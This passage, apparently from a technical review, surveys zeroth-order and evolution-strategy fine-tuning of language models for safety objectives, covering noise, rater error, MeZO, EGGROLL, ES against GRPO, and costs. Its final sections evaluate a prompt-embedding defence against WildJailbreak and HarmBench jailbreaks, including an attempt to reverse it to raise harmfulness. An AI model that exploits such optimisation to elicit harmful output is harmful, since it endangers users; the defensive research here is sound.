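Cho and Han tested this with three model sizes on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-classification task. They ran each combination of model and task for 200 updates with three random seeds. With z-scoring, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations. With raw differences, accuracy improved in five and stayed roughly where it started in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-weight model reached about 55% on GSM8K validation problems.

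With two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1. Suppose the first pair differs by one prompt and the second pair ties. The raw update moves the weights along the first noise vector and does not move them along the second. The normalised update also moves them away from the second vector, just as far, even though that pair tied. If the first vector raises the score by two prompts and the second raises it by one, the normalised update still moves the weights away from the second.

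Normalised updates also stay the same length when the differences between scores shrink, which could be a problem for safety training even with larger populations. Suppose 30 unpaired models each answer 64 prompts, and only one of the 1,920 responses is a violation. The model that gave it gets a z-score of −5.4 and the others get +0.19. The update is as long as any other, but it depends on one response. As training makes violations rarer, more updates will depend on so few responses, and the weights will keep moving based on little evidence.

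Ba and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where z-scoring gave higher rewards than no normalisation. This is probably because they scored unpaired models, which, unlike mirrored pairs, need the baseline that z-scoring supplies.

Cho and Han suggest dividing by the standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, so that tiny differences produce small updates. They have not tested this. With mirrored pairs, a trainer could also skip subtracting the mean, because the differences already average to zero over random directions.

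### Sampling noise and mirrored pairs

When a model samples its responses, its score changes from run to run. With a true violation rate of 2% and 64 independent responses, the standard error is 1.75 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself.

Sampling breaks ties, but mostly by chance. If the two models' violations are independent (ρ = 0), the tie rate in the 2% example falls from 64% to 27%. The additional differences come from sampling noise rather than the difference in weights, so a low tie rate is not evidence of a useful signal.

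Mirrored pairs could cancel this noise if both members shared it. When the two scores have equal variance, their difference has a lower variance than a single score only if their correlation is above 0.5. Ba and colleagues measured this correlation for a model with 1.5 billion weights at σ = 0.001.

| What the paired models were scored on | Correlation within pairs | Variance of the difference, relative to one score |
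|---|---|---|
| New GSM8K solutions, different random seeds | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| New GSM8K solutions, same random seed | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Loss on fixed sentiment-classification examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Log-probability of fixed GSM8K solutions | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Using the same random seed barely helped at this scale. At σ = 0.0001 it helped more, raising the correlation to 0.55 and cutting the relative variance to 0.82. The GSM8K figures are rough, since they come from 16 prompts and only four random directions.

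A relative variance of 2 does not mean that pairing is harmful, because the difference between the paired scores also contains twice the effect of the slope. With uncorrelated scores, a pair gives about as much information about the slope as two separate models with a good baseline, but it explores only one direction instead of two. This fits the training result, in which pairs gave no advantage for the same number of scored models.

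Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With fixed prompts and a consistent evaluator, this leaves no sampling noise. The score still fluctuates over short distances in weight space, but Dailey and colleagues found that it fluctuated less with 800 Sudoku problems than with 50. If the fluctuations are independent across problems, using 16 times as many problems cuts the standard deviation of the score's fluctuations to a quarter. By the formula given earlier, this would halve the best perturbation scale σ.

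Greedy decoding tests only one response per prompt, so a model that would give a harmful response in 30% of samples can pass every time. If users will receive sampled responses, the trainer is optimising a different quantity from the rate of harmful responses users will see.

### Inconsistent raters

Rating errors do the most damage when violations are rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose a rater wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and misses 10% of harmful ones, at random each time. If 2% of responses are actually harmful, the rater flags 6.7% of all responses, and nearly three quarters of those flags are wrong.

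Because of these errors, a change in the true violation rate moves the measured rate by only 85% as much, and the variance of the measured rate is 3.2 times larger. The trainer therefore needs about 4.4 times as many responses to detect the same improvement. The next table compares ways to reduce this number. It assumes independent errors and responses, and sets the number needed with a perfect rater to 1.

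| Rating method | Responses needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per response | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Majority of three ratings | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Second rating for flagged responses only, both must flag | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Taking the majority of three ratings per response reduces the number of responses needed but hardly reduces the number of ratings. Rating only the flagged responses a second time reduces both, because most responses then need just one rating. However, it raises the share of harmful responses that the raters miss from 10% to 19%, so some kinds of harm could drop out of the training signal.

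Repeated ratings do not remove systematic differences between raters. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the shares of responses that the two raters marked as harmful differed by 5.5 percentage points. If each had rated different perturbed models, that gap could have obscured the effect of the perturbations. The same raters, or the same mix of raters, should therefore rate every perturbed model in an update.

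### Graded scores and chosen prompts

Graded scores make ties rare. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an example from GRPO, which also gets no training signal when all responses to a prompt tie. A pass/fail reward was above zero for only 21 of 6,000 responses. Responses that met most of the criteria, with rubric scores as high as 0.92, received zero. Graded rewards were above zero for 62.2% of responses.

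In safety training, a graded score has the drawback of also rewarding changes to responses that were already safe. Suppose one response in a batch of 64 is harmful and scores 0.9 on a moderation scale. Making it harmless lowers the batch total by about 0.8. If the scores of the other 63 responses vary independently by about 0.1 each between perturbed models, their total also varies by about 0.8. Harmless variation in wording would then affect the update about as much as removing the violation. Counting only the part of each score above a threshold would reduce this effect but bring back some of the ties.

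Another option is to choose prompts on which the perturbed models disagree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, record the share of the population that solves each problem and keep a running average of it, p̄. They then multiply the reward for solving the problem by

w = 0.8 + exp(−3p̄)

The weight falls from 1.8 for problems that no perturbed model has solved to 0.85 for problems that all of them solve. The method also brings back problems that some of the models have solved but most still fail.

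Weighting can separate models that would otherwise tie. In one population, two perturbed models had the same raw reward, but after weighting their z-scores were −1.01 and +0.14, because they had solved different problems. On GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary ES reached 53.4%. Weighting alone raised this to 54.9%, repeating problems alone to 54.7%, and the full method to 55.7%. These gains are modest, and because GSM8K tests mathematics, they are only indirect evidence about safety.

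The method would need changes to handle rare violations. It treats a problem as mastered once the running average reaches 0.5, and then stops returning to it. A prompt on which 10% of perturbed models give dangerous instructions would therefore count as mastered, and it would also get nearly the lowest weight. A safety trainer would want to keep such prompts, so the threshold would need to be close to 1 and the weights would need to favour prompts with occasional failures.

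Choosing risky prompts can greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring. In the first table, raising the violation rate from 0.1% to 20% cut that number from 15,104 to 256. But the score no longer estimates how often the model causes harm in ordinary use. Some of the chosen prompts will also have produced violations by chance, and will look safer on the next run whether or not training helped. A small set of prompts is also easier for the model to overfit.

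A model that fails every prompt has the opposite problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied policy-gradient training on tasks the model never solved. Several baseline methods made no progress, but mixing in easier examples worked. For a base model that complies with every harmful request, the equivalent would be to add requests it sometimes refuses.

### Violations that ordinary sampling misses

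Some violations are too rare for any of these measures to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that for some queries, harmful responses appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. It estimates their probability by importance sampling, which draws responses from a less safe "proposal" model and corrects for the difference:

P(harm) = average over proposal responses y of h(y) × π_target(y) / π_proposal(y)

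Here h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a particular harmful response has probability 0.0001 under the target model and 0.2 under the proposal. Each time it is drawn from the proposal, it has a weight of 0.0005, so its average contribution is 0.0001, equal to its probability under the target. It will appear about twenty times in a hundred samples from the proposal, but almost certainly not at all in a hundred from the target.

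A trainer could collect harmful responses once and score every perturbed model in an ES population by the probability it assigns to them. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so ties would be rare. Because the texts are fixed, mirrored pairs should also cancel most of the noise, as in Ba and colleagues' measurements. But this score is differentiable, so a trainer who can run a backward pass would need ES only to save memory.

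A model trained on a fixed set of harmful texts could also make those texts less probable while still expressing the same harm in other words, so the trainer would have to collect new texts as the model changes. When responses are long, a few of them can dominate the average because the correction is a product over tokens.

Sometimes the rare event is the prompt rather than the response. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would lead to a particular output in small models that always choose the most probable token. One method searched for inputs that produce the output, then corrected the estimate to account for the search. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, and extrapolated. Both were more accurate than random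 sampling, and the search method was more accurate than extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activations instead, because text is discrete and hard to adjust in small steps. This requires access to the model's internals but, like ES, no derivative of the evaluator.

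## Scaling to large models and what it costs

Running a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. A perturbation has one random number per weight, so storing one perturbation would take another 14 gigabytes, and storing thirty would take 420 gigabytes. Zeroth-order training is practical at this size because the trainer does not have to store any perturbations.

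### Seeds, in-place changes and scalar scores

A computer generates random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. MeZO, the method of Malladi and colleagues, keeps only the seed and regenerates the noise when needed. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate the noise from the seed, add σ times the noise to the weights, overwriting them, and record the loss.
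2. Regenerate the same noise, subtract 2σ times the noise to reach the opposite perturbation, and record the loss again.
3. Regenerate the noise and add σ times the noise, which restores the original weights.
4. Regenerate it once more and subtract η × (first loss − second loss)/(2σ) times the noise, where η is the step size.

In practice, the computer handles one weight matrix at a time, so the extra memory needed is the size of the largest matrix, which is 0.86 gigabytes for a model with 66 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues also work one layer at a time for each of their 30 perturbed models.

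The same trick makes it possible to store a finished training run as just its first seed and one number per update. For 20,000 updates, this takes less than 0.1 megabytes. A low-rank adapter for the same 66-billion-weight model takes 38 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can replay the updates without the training data.

Seeds also reduce communication between machines, as they did in the 2017 experiments with games and robots. Every machine can regenerate all the noise from the seeds and compute the same update, so with 30 perturbed models the machines exchange only the seeds and 30 scores. Machines that share a gradient for 7 billion weights may exchange gigabytes per update.

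Adding hardware still gives diminishing returns. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured how long its version of ES took to reach 76% accuracy on GSM8K. It took about 290 minutes with 8 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) and just under 80 minutes with 128. The paper calls this scaling near-linear, but 16 times the hardware made training only about 3.6 times faster.

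### What MeZO achieved

MeZO used as little as one-twelfth of the memory of ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was mixed. On a model with 13 billion weights, its best variant nearly matched fine-tuning on reading comprehension (84.7 against 84.9 on SQuAD). It fell well short on some other tasks, including CommitmentBank, which tests whether a text commits its author to a claim (69.6% against 83.9%).

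Malladi and colleagues also used MeZO to train models with 30 and 66 billion weights. Training raised the 66-billion-weight model's accuracy on sentiment classification from 57.5% to 93.6%, compared with 89.3% when it was given worked examples in its prompt instead. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 66.4% after training, slightly below the 67.2% it scored before. They did not fine-tune this model with backpropagation, so the results show that MeZO can improve a model of that size but not how much accuracy it loses relative to backpropagation.

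MeZO can use less computation than ordinary fine-tuning. On a model with 30 billion weights, it used half as many GPU-hours because each step was 7.74 times faster and needed an eighth as many GPUs. Malladi and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the implementation. Their comparison also leaves out gradient checkpointing, a common technique that saves memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass.

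The experiment closest to safety training replaced the usual loss with accuracy for classification and with F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for SQuAD. Neither score has a useful derivative. The classification model had 350 million weights.

| Training method and objective | SST-2 | SST-5 | SNLI | TREC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.0 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
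| Backpropagation on the loss | 93.9 | 55.9 | 88.7 | 97.3 | 84.2 |
| MeZO on the loss | 93.3 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 94.3 | 84.7 |
| MeZO on accuracy or F1 | 92.7 | 48.9 | 82.7 | 68.6 | 78.5 |

The last two rows use the same kind of optimiser, so the difference between them mostly reflects the objective. Switching from the loss to accuracy lowered performance by less than a point on SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment) and SNLI (whether one sentence supports another), but by 26 points on TREC (question classification). This may be partly because accuracy produces more ties between perturbed models than the loss does. MeZO can therefore learn from a score that has no gradient, but it does better with a smooth loss.

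### Searching fewer dimensions

Several later methods restrict the noise to part of the model. Sparse MeZO, by Liu and colleagues, perturbs and updates only the weights with small values. On RTE, its accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than MeZO's, and it trained 3.5 times faster.

SubZero, by Yu and colleagues, perturbs each weight matrix only within a low-rank subspace, so the perturbation depends on far fewer random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues describe SubZero as an extension of MeZO that improves convergence.

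ESSA restricts the search much further. It first trains low-rank adapters on example answers using backpropagation, then applies singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each of several axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are called singular values. ESSA keeps the rotations fixed and searches only over the larger singular values.

Suppose a model has 28 layers, with adapters on four matrices in each, and every adapter is the product of two thin matrices of rank 16. These thin matrices have 28 × 4 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 singular values in total, and the top 40% are about 1,400 numbers. Searching over so few numbers lets ESSA use CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from earlier scores which directions to perturb more. CMA-ES keeps a table with one entry for every pair of numbers, about two million here, which would be impossible for billions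 of weights.

On GSM8K, with a 7-billion-weight mathematics model and 8 GPUs, ESSA passed 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50 minutes to approach that level. However, the two methods ran on different software, and GRPO used a single configuration. ESSA also scored 19,200 responses per update (192 candidates each answered 100 problems), while GRPO scored at most 320. ESSA's speed is useful when scoring is nearly free, as it is for arithmetic, but may not be when each score costs money.

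Adapters of rank 64, which have a larger search space, learned more slowly than those of rank 4 to 32 and reached lower accuracy. Populations above 192 brought little or no improvement. ESSA's main limitation for safety training is that it can only strengthen or weaken directions found in the first stage. If the example answers never included refusals, there may be no refusal direction to strengthen.

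### Does ES beat GRPO?

Qiu and colleagues searched over all the weights with a population of only 30, which is enough when the total curvature is modest. Their main comparison used the Countdown number puzzle, with 200 training problems and 2,000 test problems. ES ran for 500 updates, and the policy gradient methods used the same number of scored responses as ES.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. PPO is an older policy gradient method that trains a second network to predict rewards. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO, run here without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The GRPO column gives the best of three versions.

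| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

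ES outperformed the other methods on every model, using the same settings throughout. But the choice of GRPO implementation mattered as much as the choice of method. On the smallest model, one implementation reached 0.5% and another 13.0%. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for PPO and the weaker GRPO implementation. They ran the stronger implementation and Dr. GRPO with the library's standard configuration for mathematics, so the best competitors may not have been well tuned.

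Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the ES code of Qiu and colleagues. They trained two models on Countdown and three mathematics benchmarks, with 200 training problems for each, and reported the best validation accuracy in percent.

| Task | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO | Llama 3.2 1B, ES | Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO |
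|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO was ahead on seven of the eight model–task pairs, usually by three or four points. With Llama, however, its lead was negligible on OlympiadBench and 22 points on Countdown.

Both papers trained these two models on Countdown. With Llama, their ES results are close (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO reached 14.9% for Qiu and colleagues and 37.6% for Abdi and colleagues. Abdi and colleagues used the same library and KL penalty as Qiu and colleagues' stronger GRPO runs. But they sampled 30 responses per prompt instead of 8, and split each batch of 200 problems into mini-batches of 32, which allows several updates per batch. Any of these differences could have helped GRPO, and neither paper tests them separately.

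Both methods did much better with Qwen in the second paper. ES rose from 37.3% to 53.0%, a bigger change than the gap between the methods in either paper. Abdi and colleagues changed the ES setup by adding the chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends, and by switching from bfloat16 to float16, another 16-bit number format with finer spacing. Both changes improved accuracy in some cases.

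Rounding may explain why the number format matters. The published ES procedure adds each perturbed model's contribution to the weights separately. With N = 30 and α = 0.0005, a typical contribution is about 0.00002 per weight. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so most of these additions would leave the weight unchanged. Float16 values there are about eight times closer together, so many more of the additions would change it.

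Reporting the best validation score also favours the method whose scores fluctuate more, because it selects lucky checkpoints. This could matter for gaps of a few points, but not for a gap of 22.

Other comparisons don't show a consistent winner. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which also trained all the weights and ran GRPO without a KL penalty, found similar accuracy for ES and GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues found that ES scored 35% on Countdown and GRPO scored 23% with the same GPU and training time. Their model was RWKV-7, a recurrent network whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. This let ES generate 1,024 responses at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. When they fine-tuned Qwen models, which use the more common transformer architecture, ES and GRPO performed similarly.

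ES and GRPO therefore seem to perform roughly equally well on mathematics and puzzles, with implementation often mattering more than the choice of method. Accuracy is not yet a good reason to choose ES over GRPO for a safety score that both can use.

### Low-rank noise

Full-weight ES becomes slow when the population is large. A GPU can multiply numbers faster than it can fetch them from memory, so it runs a model efficiently by loading each weight matrix once and using it for many responses. If every response comes from a different perturbed model, the GPU has to load a different matrix for each response. Qiu and colleagues limit this problem by having each perturbed model answer many prompts, but a population in the thousands then takes a lot of compute.

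Sarkar and colleagues solve it with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each m × n weight matrix M from two thin random matrices, A (m × r) and B (n × r):

E = ABᵀ/√r

Each entry of E has mean 0 and variance 1, as in ordinary ES, but the entries are no longer independent. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1, the computer generates 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input x, the perturbed layer then computes

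(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

Every perturbed model uses the same M, so the GPU can compute the first term for the whole population together, and the second term is a small correction for each model. EGGROLL reached 91% of the speed of simply running the model and was over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES at large population sizes.

Each perturbation has rank r, but the update is a weighted sum of N perturbations and can have a higher rank, up to Nr or the full rank of the matrix, whichever is smaller. This is an important difference from methods that search only within a fixed adapter.

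Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model on mathematics for 12 hours with 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025, but only from 11% to 13% on HMMT, a harder competition. GRPO with the Adam optimiser would have needed too much memory at this model size.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, UNROLLED*, worked out what the low-rank shortcut costs in accuracy. If the score is linear near the current weights, the expected squared error of an estimate from N directions, divided by the squared length of the gradient, is

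[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N

Ordinary ES has the same formula without the last term in the brackets. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 1, that term increases the error by only 0.098%.

Low-rank noise can also bias the average update. There is no bias when the score is quadratic in the weights, but Kaya and Hashemi constructed an example in which rank-one noise pushes the weights away from a maximum. They found no sign of this in language models. Increasing the rank from 1 to 8 brought no reproducible benefit and made each update take 12% to 25% longer. Raising the perturbation scale σ from 0.001 to 0.004 had a much larger effect, cutting the average reward of small models by 70% to 100%.

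EGGROLL scores each direction twice, as a mirrored pair. LOO-ROLL, a variant of EGGROLL, scores each direction once and subtracts the average score of the other perturbed models. This covers twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which roughly halved the squared error of the estimated update.

The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, when LOO-ROLL replaced EGGROLL. Each row is an average over five pairs of runs, and all the models are from the Qwen3 family.

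| Weights | Test | Same number of evaluations | Same training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | GSM8K | −4.8 | +24.9 |
| 1.7 billion | GSM8K | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| 1.7 billion | MATH-500 | −0.1 | +12.2 |
| 8 billion | GSM8K | −1.1 | +14.1 |
| 8 billion | MATH-500 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| 14 billion | GSM8K | −0.1 | +7.9 |
| 14 billion | MATH-500 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

Halving the error made almost no difference when LOO-ROLL used its savings for extra directions, which fits the earlier finding that, with a fixed step size, a larger population eventually stops helping. The gains came from using the savings for extra updates. In the 14-billion-weight MATH-500 runs, LOO-ROLL completed an average of 523 updates in about 29 hours, while EGGROLL completed 200. Both methods used EGGROLL's step size, so a larger step might have given EGGROLL some of the same improvement. On Countdown, LOO-ROLL showed no clear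 advantage.

### The largest models

The largest language model in this literature appears to be OPT-175B, with 175 billion weights. *ZO2* (2025) describes a system that can train it with 18 gigabytes of GPU memory by keeping weights in the computer's main memory and moving them to the GPU as needed. This shows that the training fits on modest hardware, but not how good the resulting model is. MeZO's 66-billion-weight model is the largest with the accuracy results described above.

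Experiments with training on scores for generated text have used smaller models. Korotyshova and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights, but searched only over singular values. Full-weight training has reached models with 14 billion weights, in experiments by Sarkar and colleagues, Kaya and Hashemi, and Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%.

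Most of this work comes from universities, and it doesn't show whether any frontier developer uses zeroth-order training for its own models. OpenAI researchers developed the 2017 version of ES, but they did so for games and simulated robots. Qiu and colleagues mention frontier laboratories only as owners of clusters large enough to run ES on thousands of GPUs.

### The evaluation budget

Saving memory does not necessarily save computation. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often needs substantial GPU time and trains slowly when few GPUs share the work. In an extreme case, Sarkar and colleagues trained an integer language model from scratch with over a million perturbations per update, which took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation baseline.

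A moderate fine-tuning run might make 300 updates, each scoring 30 perturbed models on 200 prompts. Each update needs 30 × 200 = 6,000 responses, so the whole run needs 1.8 million. Scoring the unperturbed model at every update adds 60,000 more.

At 300 tokens per response, the run generates 540 million tokens. A GPU that produces 5,000 tokens a second across many parallel responses would take 30 hours, and ten GPUs would take at least three hours.

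A GRPO run with 30 responses to each of the 200 prompts would also need 1.8 million responses for 300 updates, plus a forward and backward pass over them, which ES avoids. But GRPO commonly uses groups of 8 responses, which would reduce the total to 480,000. GRPO can also make several updates from the same responses. It adjusts for how much more or less likely each response has become since sampling, and limits how far that adjustment can push the model. ES normally generates and scores a new population for every update.

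The evaluator's cost comes on top of generation. The prices and times below are illustrative.

| Evaluator | Assumed cost of one score | ES, 1.8 million responses | GRPO, 480,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.01 seconds on one processor core | 5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Paid classifier | $0.001 | $1,800 | $480 |
| Human rater | 30 seconds at $20 an hour | $300,000 | $80,000 |

Scoring text with a program takes little compute, since 60 cores would finish the ES run's scoring in five minutes. Scoring agents takes longer because each agent has to act in a sandbox before a program can check what it did. If each attempt takes two minutes, 1.8 million attempts take 60,000 hours, or 60 hours with a thousand sandboxes running at once.

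The cost of a paid classifier depends mainly on its price per response. Using a large language model to judge the responses at one cent each would cost $18,000. A free moderation service may still limit the number of requests. At 1,000 requests a minute, scoring would take 30 hours, the same time one GPU would need to generate the text.

Human raters would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Even with 50 people rating at once, each update would take an hour, and the GPUs would be idle for most of that hour.

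Some published runs are much larger than this example. Qiu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on 4 × 4 Sudoku for 2,500 updates. In each update, 32 perturbed models each answered 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million responses over the run. A program can check a Sudoku grid almost instantly, but 64 million safety scores at a tenth of a cent each would cost $64,000.

Human ratings are more useful outside the training loop, where they can train a reward model. Twenty thousand ratings would cover only three updates of the 1.8-million-response run if used directly, but a reward model trained on them could score every response.

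## Experiments that used a safety objective

Researchers have tried zeroth-order methods on several safety problems. Saglam and Kalogerias minimised a moderation score that has no usable gradient, but they adjusted prompts rather than the model's weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, and Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, trained weights, but on ordinary losses that backpropagation can handle. Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, came closest to training weights on a score with no usable gradient, using a learned reward model as the evaluator. None of the four trained weights directly on a moderation service, a human rater or a safety rule.

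| Experiment | What the noise perturbs | Objective | Usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time safety alignment | a prompt's embeddings | worst category score from a moderation service | no |
| Refinement after safety training | weights | loss on training examples | yes |
| Unlearning | weights | losses for forgetting some text and retaining other text | yes |
| Preference optimisation | weights | a reward model's scores for generated responses | only through a policy gradient |

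### Adjusting the prompt instead of the weights

Saglam and Kalogerias call their method test-time safety alignment (TSA). It runs separately for every prompt and treats the prompt's embeddings as the variables to optimise. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate a response of 128 tokens and send it to OpenAI's moderation service. The objective is the highest of the 13 category scores. If it is below 0.1, stop.
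2. Make eight copies of the embeddings, add different random noise to each, and generate and score a response to each copy.
3. Estimate the gradient from the eight differences between the noisy copies' scores and the original score. Divide the estimate by its length and take a step of fixed size that lowers the score.
4. If the new embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the original ones, pull them back to that limit.

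The method runs for up to ten rounds and keeps the embeddings with the lowest score. A full round takes nine responses and nine calls to the service. The similarity limit is loose, since it allows an angle of 78 degrees, but the changes were small enough that the token nearest to each adjusted embedding was always the original one. The prompt therefore reads the same, although the model responds to it differently.

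This objective is non-differentiable, but a policy gradient could still work. TSA needs access to the embeddings, and Saglam and Kalogerias note that this access is available for open-weight models but not for models behind an API. Anyone with the weights can also backpropagate the log-probability of a sampled response to the embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias rule out backpropagation through the model as too computationally demanding. The advantages of the zeroth-order estimate here are that it uses little memory and works with fast inference-only software.

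They tested five chat models on two sets of harmful prompts. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests disguised with tactics such as role play, and HarmBench has 400 direct ones. The sampling temperature was 0.1, so the models nearly always picked the most probable token. The table shows how many prompts led to a response that the service flagged.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | Average rounds on WildJailbreak |
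|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.2 |

TSA removed every flag for four of the five models. For Gemma, about a fifth of the flagged WildJailbreak prompts and a third of the flagged HarmBench prompts were still flagged afterward. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's embeddings, with 1,152 numbers per token, may leave too little room to find a safe direction, or that its safety training may be too limited for a nearby prompt to produce a safe response. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 8-billion-weight Llama needed fewer rounds than the 14-billion-weight Qwen.

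The Llama experiments compared TSA with three other defences that leave the weights unchanged. SmoothLLM changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. AdaSteer shifts the model's internal activations along directions associated with refusal and harm. RESTA adds random noise to the embeddings of ten copies and chooses the first ten tokens of the response by a vote across the copies.

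| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Flagged, WildJailbreak | Flagged, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| TSA | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours TSA because it is the only one of the four methods that uses the moderation service while choosing a response. A closer baseline would sample nine responses at a higher temperature and return the one with the lowest moderation score. This would use as many resources as one round of TSA, without needing a gradient estimate.

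### What the moderation scores can establish

Every score in these results came from the same service whose scores TSA optimises, and no other classifier or person judged the responses. For the four successful models, the highest scores after TSA were between 0.096 and 0.100, just under the stopping limit. The service is unlikely to flag a response once the search has brought its score below that limit. The zeros in the table therefore show that the search nearly always succeeds, usually within about two rounds, but not that the final responses are harmless.

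TSA also can't correct harm that the service misses. If a harmful response initially scores below 0.1, the method stops without changing it. This could happen fairly often with instructions for illicit acts, one of the service's weaker categories in OpenAI's tests. Harm that appears after the first 128 tokens would also go undetected. Saglam and Kalogerias consider this length sufficient because any harmful passage within it raises the score.

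The gradient estimate may matter less than the results suggest. The harmful WildJailbreak prompts average 142 tokens, and Llama's embeddings have 4,096 numbers per token, so the search space has about 580,000 dimensions. The earlier formula, √(N/d), gives a cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of about 0.004 with eight noisy copies and 0.001 with one. Llama's results hardly changed when the number of copies varied between 1 and 32. Saglam and Kalogerias infer that many directions lead to safe responses, so a crude estimate is enough.

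Another possibility is that almost any small change to the embeddings would often turn a harmful response into a refusal. RESTA's random noise removed few flags, which is evidence against this. But RESTA follows the majority of its noisy copies, whereas TSA can stop at the first response that passes. A better test would replace TSA's steps with random ones of the same length and keep its stopping rule.

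The test on harmless prompts is also limited. WildJailbreak includes 210 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The service flagged between zero and three of each model's responses before TSA and none afterwards, and the average scores did not rise. The original averages were between 0.011 and 0.023, so at most 23% of the responses can have scored 0.1 or more. Those that scored lower passed immediately and stayed unchanged. A moderation score can't show whether the changed responses still answered the question, because a needless refusal also gets a low score.

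Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to run the method in reverse, to make responses more harmful, but it failed. They explain that an aligned model's usual responses already score close to zero, as do its responses to slightly perturbed prompts. The differences between scores are therefore mostly noise, which is a continuous form of the problem of tied scores. This failure does not make the models safe from attackers who have the weights, since they can use backpropagation.

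TSA took between 12 and 28 seconds per WildJailbreak prompt on two GPUs, and it has to repeat the whole process for each prompt. The paper's timings show that 65% to 90% of this time went to work other than waiting for the moderation service, mainly generating text, although the paper calls that wait the main constraint on speed. TSA never changes the model's weights, so it can't make the model forget other skills or teach it anything.

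### A second classifier in the detoxification experiments

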